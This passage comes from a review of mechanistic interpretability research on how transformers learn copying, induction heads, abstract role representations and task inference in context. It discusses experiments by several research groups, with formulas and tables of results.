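Retrieval and binding work less well as an explanation of what happens before and after copying. Before there is anything to copy, the model has to work out that "hot" and "cold" are opposites, or that 22 is 17 more than 5. Afterward, later layers have to apply that relation to a new word or number. Matching and copying can't do either step. A defender could attribute both to ordinary language processing, which is reasonable for antonyms and perhaps for addition, but that processing would then supply most of the explanation. Retrieval and binding would explain how evidence from the examples reaches the end of the prompt, while the ability to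 answer "open" with "closed" would come from what the model had already learned about opposites.

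## How training produces operations that carry over

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the next token of the training text more probable, which doesn't require the model to learn general operations. The model could predict many tokens by storing particular pairs, such as "Holmes" after "Sherlock", or by copying whatever followed the earlier occurrence of a token, as an induction circuit does. Copying helps with any text that repeats itself, not just texts that contain a particular pair. When the training text contains a great many different pairs, training on each one does little to store that pair, but training on all of them moves the weights towards copying. This argument fails if the model can predict the training text just as well from a few stored facts or a fixed layout.

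### Copying by content or by position

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) proves a version of this argument for a small task. A trigger token appears twice among random filler, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In training, the two stretches of filler always have the same length, $\ell$. With $\ell=3$, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. The model can match the trigger with its earlier occurrence, or it can link position 9 to position 5. Both methods give perfect accuracy in training, but only matching works when the two stretches differ in length.

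The proof concerns a one-layer transformer that already receives the previous token's identity at each position, after one large training step on each of its two weight matrices. Every training sequence strengthens the match. It also strengthens a positional link, but sequences with different lengths strengthen different links. If $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with length $\ell$, the strength of the strongest link relative to the match is roughly

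$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

This is 1 if every sequence has $\ell=3$, and about 0.27 if $\ell$ varies evenly from 3 to 8. The model copies correctly for any two lengths when $R$ is low enough, but fails on some prompts with unequal lengths when $R$ is too high. Kawata and colleagues saw a similar but less sharp change in a three-layer transformer with ordinary training.

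The threshold for $R$ is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of different trigger tokens, so more triggers make the general solution harder to learn. This is because the simplified model learns to match each trigger separately. What it learns carries over to new positions, but the theorem doesn't cover tokens that were never triggers in training.

Natural text repeats itself less neatly. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much repetition a two-layer language model needs. They generated training text from real statistics of neighbouring tokens and controlled two properties. The frequency $f$ is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, where some token B followed the earlier A. The reliability $r$ is how often B then follows again. Induction heads formed above a boundary of about

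$$r=0.156\,f^{-0.378}$$

If 10% of tokens are such repeats, B has to follow about 37% of the time, rising to about 89% if only 1% are. The strength of the induction heads was more than twice as sensitive to how reliably B followed as to how often the repeats occurred. Training therefore favours copying when copying usually gives the right answer, not merely when tokens repeat.

### Swapping the role inside a trained network

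Copying works for any token, but rules like ABA also require a model to represent roles. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) tested which training data produce such representations. Li and Webb trained networks from scratch on prompts with one complete example and the first two tokens of another. For instance, the answer to "iac ilege iac ks ixe" is "ks" because the rule is ABA, and the answer to "iac ilege ilege ks ixe" is "ixe" because the rule is ABB. Their main network has the same design and size as GPT-2 small.

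The two examples differ only in their third token. At that position, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream over many ABA prompts, giving $\hat e_A$, and over ABB prompts built from the same tokens, giving $\hat e_B$. The difference between the averages should contain the role but not the particular tokens. To swap the role in an ABA prompt, they changed the activation $z$ at this position in every layer:

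$$z\leftarrow z-\hat e_A+\hat e_B$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires. A high rate means that one vector can change the rule whatever the tokens are. The table compares the least and most varied training data:

| What varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | Most varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
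| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules (100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens with a fixed role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

These results strongly support the view that varied data favour an abstract code, though some comparisons are better evidence than others. With only 200 examples, the networks memorised their training data and failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate isn't evidence of how a successful network works. The networks with 100 tokens and two rules did generalise to new prompts, so their 5% flip rate is more informative. But the ten rules also came with longer examples, such as ABCBA, so the number of rules was not the only difference.

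### High accuracy without the rule

The comparison with fixed roles explains how a network can be nearly perfect on familiar data without learning the rule. If "iac" and "ks" only ever have role A in training, and "ilege" and "ixe" only ever have role B, the third token alone determines which token of the new pair is the answer. The answer is the first token if the third token is an A token and the second if it is a B token, so the network never has to compare the third token with the two before it.

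Li and Webb then reversed the roles. In "ilege iac ilege ixe ks", the rule is still ABA, so the right answer is "ixe". The shortcut selects "ks" because "ilege" was always a B token in training. Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and completely fixed roles had almost perfect accuracy on the familiar assignment but failed on the reversed one. Li and Webb also used reversed prompts to measure the flip rate for this comparison, so the low flip rate and the failure to generalise are not independent findings.

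Networks with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test even when every token had a fixed role during training. This is probably because the shortcut requires the network to store a role for each token, while comparing two tokens takes no more machinery with 10,000 tokens than with 100. If so, fixed roles are a problem mainly when there are few of them to memorise.

Longer training also raised the flip rate with 50 or 100 tokens, but the sharp rise came long after accuracy had levelled off. With 50 tokens, the GPT-2-sized network had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy converged, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A much smaller network, with two layers of two heads each, already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacks the capacity for the statistical shortcut. If so, larger networks could sometimes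 take longer to learn a general solution.

### A rotation, and a network without attention

Two of Li and Webb's findings make these results harder to use as support for the reuse claim. First, like the Llama model that Yang and colleagues studied, the transformers had symbol abstraction heads that detect the role in the example, but they lacked the symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads that Llama uses to produce the answer.

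The last position holds both tokens of the new pair, in separate subspaces for role A and role B. Later layers rotate these subspaces, depending on the rule, so that the right token ends up where the output layer can read it. To check this, Li and Webb trained simple classifiers on ABA prompts and tested them on ABB prompts, and vice versa. The classifiers perfectly tracked a token's role in the first five layers and whether it was the right answer in the last five. This pattern fits a rotation, but the evidence is correlational.

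A network can therefore represent roles abstractly without using them through the same operations as a large language model. Li and Webb suggest that the missing heads might form if training included more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

Second, the networks don't need attention. A plain MLP, which received the whole prompt as one long vector, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs with 10,000 tokens. Its flip rate fell with fixed roles much as the transformer's did. It took about 40,000 steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Transformers that used the same matrix for queries, keys and values, or separate MLP weights for each position, also reached 100%. Replacing the dot product in attention with a small network gave a flip rate of about 90%.

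So a high flip rate is not evidence that a network has retrieval heads, or any other kind of head. The test is also less precise in an MLP, which has no separate stream for each position, so the researchers have to add the vector to its entire internal state. The task may also suit MLPs unusually well, because every prompt had the same five positions and the network could learn separate weights for each one. There is no obvious reason why an MLP trained this way would recognise the same pattern if it started one token later, whereas attention can apply one comparison at many positions. Li and Webb did not test this kind of generalisation.

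The results also extended to binding. Each prompt gave two name-attribute pairs and then repeated one name as the question, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", but with arbitrary tokens in place of the words. Swapping the binding IDs at the position of the question made both a transformer and an MLP give the other attribute in 100% of cases. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the answer switched in 23% of cases, but the rate was at or near its maximum for all larger vocabularies.

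When each token was always an entity or always an attribute in training, the flip rate for binding fell to 44%, a smaller drop than for the rules. The smaller drop makes sense because fixed roles are less useful for binding. If "Alice" and "Bob" are both entities, the network can't use their roles to identify which one the question repeats.

### When copying heads appear

A model may get little benefit from an operation until all of its parts work, which could explain why induction heads form so suddenly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) offer a more exact explanation for one part, the head that copies the previous token. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable after training on $P$ sequences, given a preference for small weights. Attending equally to every position needs only small weights, while attending sharply to the previous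 position needs larger weights but predicts better. As $P$ grows, better predictions count for more relative to the preference for small weights.

With softmax attention, equal attention and copying are both stable over a range of $P$, and the more probable pattern changes abruptly from equal attention to copying. In the main experiment, this change came at about 300 sequences, and networks trained in the ordinary way followed the prediction closely. The critical amount of data grows roughly as $L(\ln L)^2$ for sequences of length $L$. Without the softmax, the head first attends equally to everything, and then its attention gradually sharpens. The theory covers a single head on a supervised copying task, and the jump depends on the amount of data rather than training time, so the theory explains at best part of what happens when a language model is trained.

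In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed the training of Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten runs of each size from different random starting weights. For each run, they found when the model first gave the right next token for prompts such as a repeated series of digits. Models of the same size acquired this ability at very different times, and some of the smallest never did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average.

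To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that succeeded with the one just before it. They imposed the later checkpoint's attention patterns on up to 16 heads of the earlier one, without changing what those heads copied. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information once attention delivered it. They selected the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which may exaggerate the result, but it is still good evidence that learning where to attend was the main obstacle for these simple tasks.

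The random timing seems to conflict with the work by Aoyama and colleagues, who could predict when induction heads form very accurately ($r=0.986$). For batches of $B$ sequences, each $C$ tokens long, the number of training updates was about

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion weights, made no significant difference. But this formula concerns the strongest induction head in a model, and answering a particular prompt may require several heads to work together. Even if the first head forms when the formula predicts, the combination a task needs could form earlier, later or not at all.

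### Phases in learning to infer a task

Development is more complicated if the answer isn't in the prompt. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a small attention network on three tasks, each of which assigned labels to the same 64 classes of item in a different way. A prompt gave four labelled items from one task and then an item from a class that usually wasn't among them. The network learned in three phases:

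| Phase | What the network used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new item only | 30–40% |
| 2 | The new item and the labels in the examples | about 75% |
| 3 | The new item and the pairing of each example with its label | 100% |

Using the labels without their items may seem pointless, but it can rule out answers. Suppose that there are two tasks and $K$ classes, each with its own label, and the network remembers that the answer is "red" in one task and "blue" in the other. If "blue" appears as the label of a different item, "blue" can't be the answer. With four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the network has to guess, so its expected accuracy is

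$$\frac12+\frac{2}{K-1}$$

This comes to 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32. Networks that Minegishi and colleagues restricted to this method matched the formula almost exactly. In the original network, accuracy on prompts with shuffled labels also rose in the second phase, as we would expect if the network wasn't using the pairings. Something similar may explain why Gemma can name an athlete's sport after examples with the wrong pairs.

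In the third phase, the first layer joins each item to its label, much as the previous-token head does in an induction circuit. The second layer then combines the pairs to identify the task, whereas an induction head would retrieve one of them. This supports a limited form of the reuse claim, in which copying and task inference share their first step but not their second. However, the experiment shows only that the circuits are similar, and did not test whether learning copying speeds up learning task inference, or the reverse. The network also had to distinguish only three tasks, all seen in training, so it did not have to infer a new rule.

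With two attention heads instead of one, accuracy rose smoothly even though the attention patterns still changed abruptly. A smooth improvement in a large model could therefore hide similar phases. In GPT-2 XL, attention from labels to their examples is strongest in earlier layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels is strongest in later ones. We would expect this order from the small network, but Minegishi and colleagues did not ablate the heads involved.

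### Carrying a circuit into a new vocabulary

If an induction circuit matches tokens without depending on what they are, it should survive a change of vocabulary. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues tested this in *What Survives the Reset* (2026), using networks with 127 million weights. They trained a network, the donor, on up to 100 million words, then gave it a new tokenizer and reset its token vectors and output layer, so that only the layers in between kept what they had learned. After training on another 10 million words of English, the best donors had up to 45% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than networks that started from random weights. Donors first trained on German or Turkish had 35% and 37% lower perplexity, so most of the benefit did not come from knowledge of English.

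To locate the benefit, Fittschen and colleagues transplanted parts of the English donor into a random network. They also did the reverse, resetting the same parts in the donor. The table gives the share of the donor's advantage that each network had after 30 million words:

| Parts | Transplanted into a random network | Reset in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
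| First layer and the six heads of the induction circuit | 79% | 6% |

A hand-built circuit, based on measurements of the donor but using none of its weights, gave 102% of the advantage. The benefit therefore came from what the circuit does, not from facts about language in its weights. The donor's induction heads also stayed in almost the same places when training continued with different random seeds, whereas in networks without a donor, induction heads formed in different places each time.

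This is the clearest causal evidence that a general operation learned in one training run can carry over to another with different tokens. But the advantage nearly disappeared after 300 million words, because the other networks had learned their own circuits by then. Fittschen and colleagues measured perplexity after further training and did not test in-context learning, so the experiment shows that the operation can be reused, but not how much a model relies on it for a new task in a prompt.

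### Where reuse should fail in large models

If large models learn as these small ones do, reuse should be weakest where the training text made a shortcut reliable. Large models have far bigger vocabularies than the ones that caused trouble for Li and Webb's networks, so shortcuts that store a role for every token should rarely help. Formats with few symbols that usually appear in the same places are more likely to cause problems. Answer letters, truth values and single digits are plausible examples.

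The direct test would reverse the usual roles of such tokens in a large model and compare the results with those for invented words in the same format. Li and Webb did this only in networks they trained themselves. The closest evidence from pretrained models comes from Song and colleagues, who compared arbitrary symbols with ordinary names and labels. Their results fit the prediction, but they didn't test reversed roles.

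The evidence better supports the opposite prediction, that copying should be general because text repeats so many different things. In the Pythia models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones. Rules should be less general than copying, since ordinary text contains few kinds of rule that apply to arbitrary tokens. The partial overlap between the heads for ABA rules and letter strings fits this prediction. A proper test would need common tokens arranged in patterns that are rare in text.

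Models should also have trouble when the relevant material is hard to find, even if they have a suitable operation. In one of the artificial tasks that Baherwani and colleagues studied, each symbol depended on three neighbouring symbols in the previous row. With rows of 512 symbols, the networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps, although they easily learned the same kind of rule with short rows. Adding a bias towards the right positions almost completely removed the difficulty. Language models recall pairs from a list less well when unrelated text separates the list from the question, but this could also be because the stored information fades or becomes ambiguous.

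Two models with the same design and training data may reuse an operation for different sets of tasks because their random starting weights differ. Baherwani and colleagues confirmed this kind of variation for a few simple tasks in small Pythia models. All ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to repeat digits, so in much larger models the variation may appear only on harder tasks.
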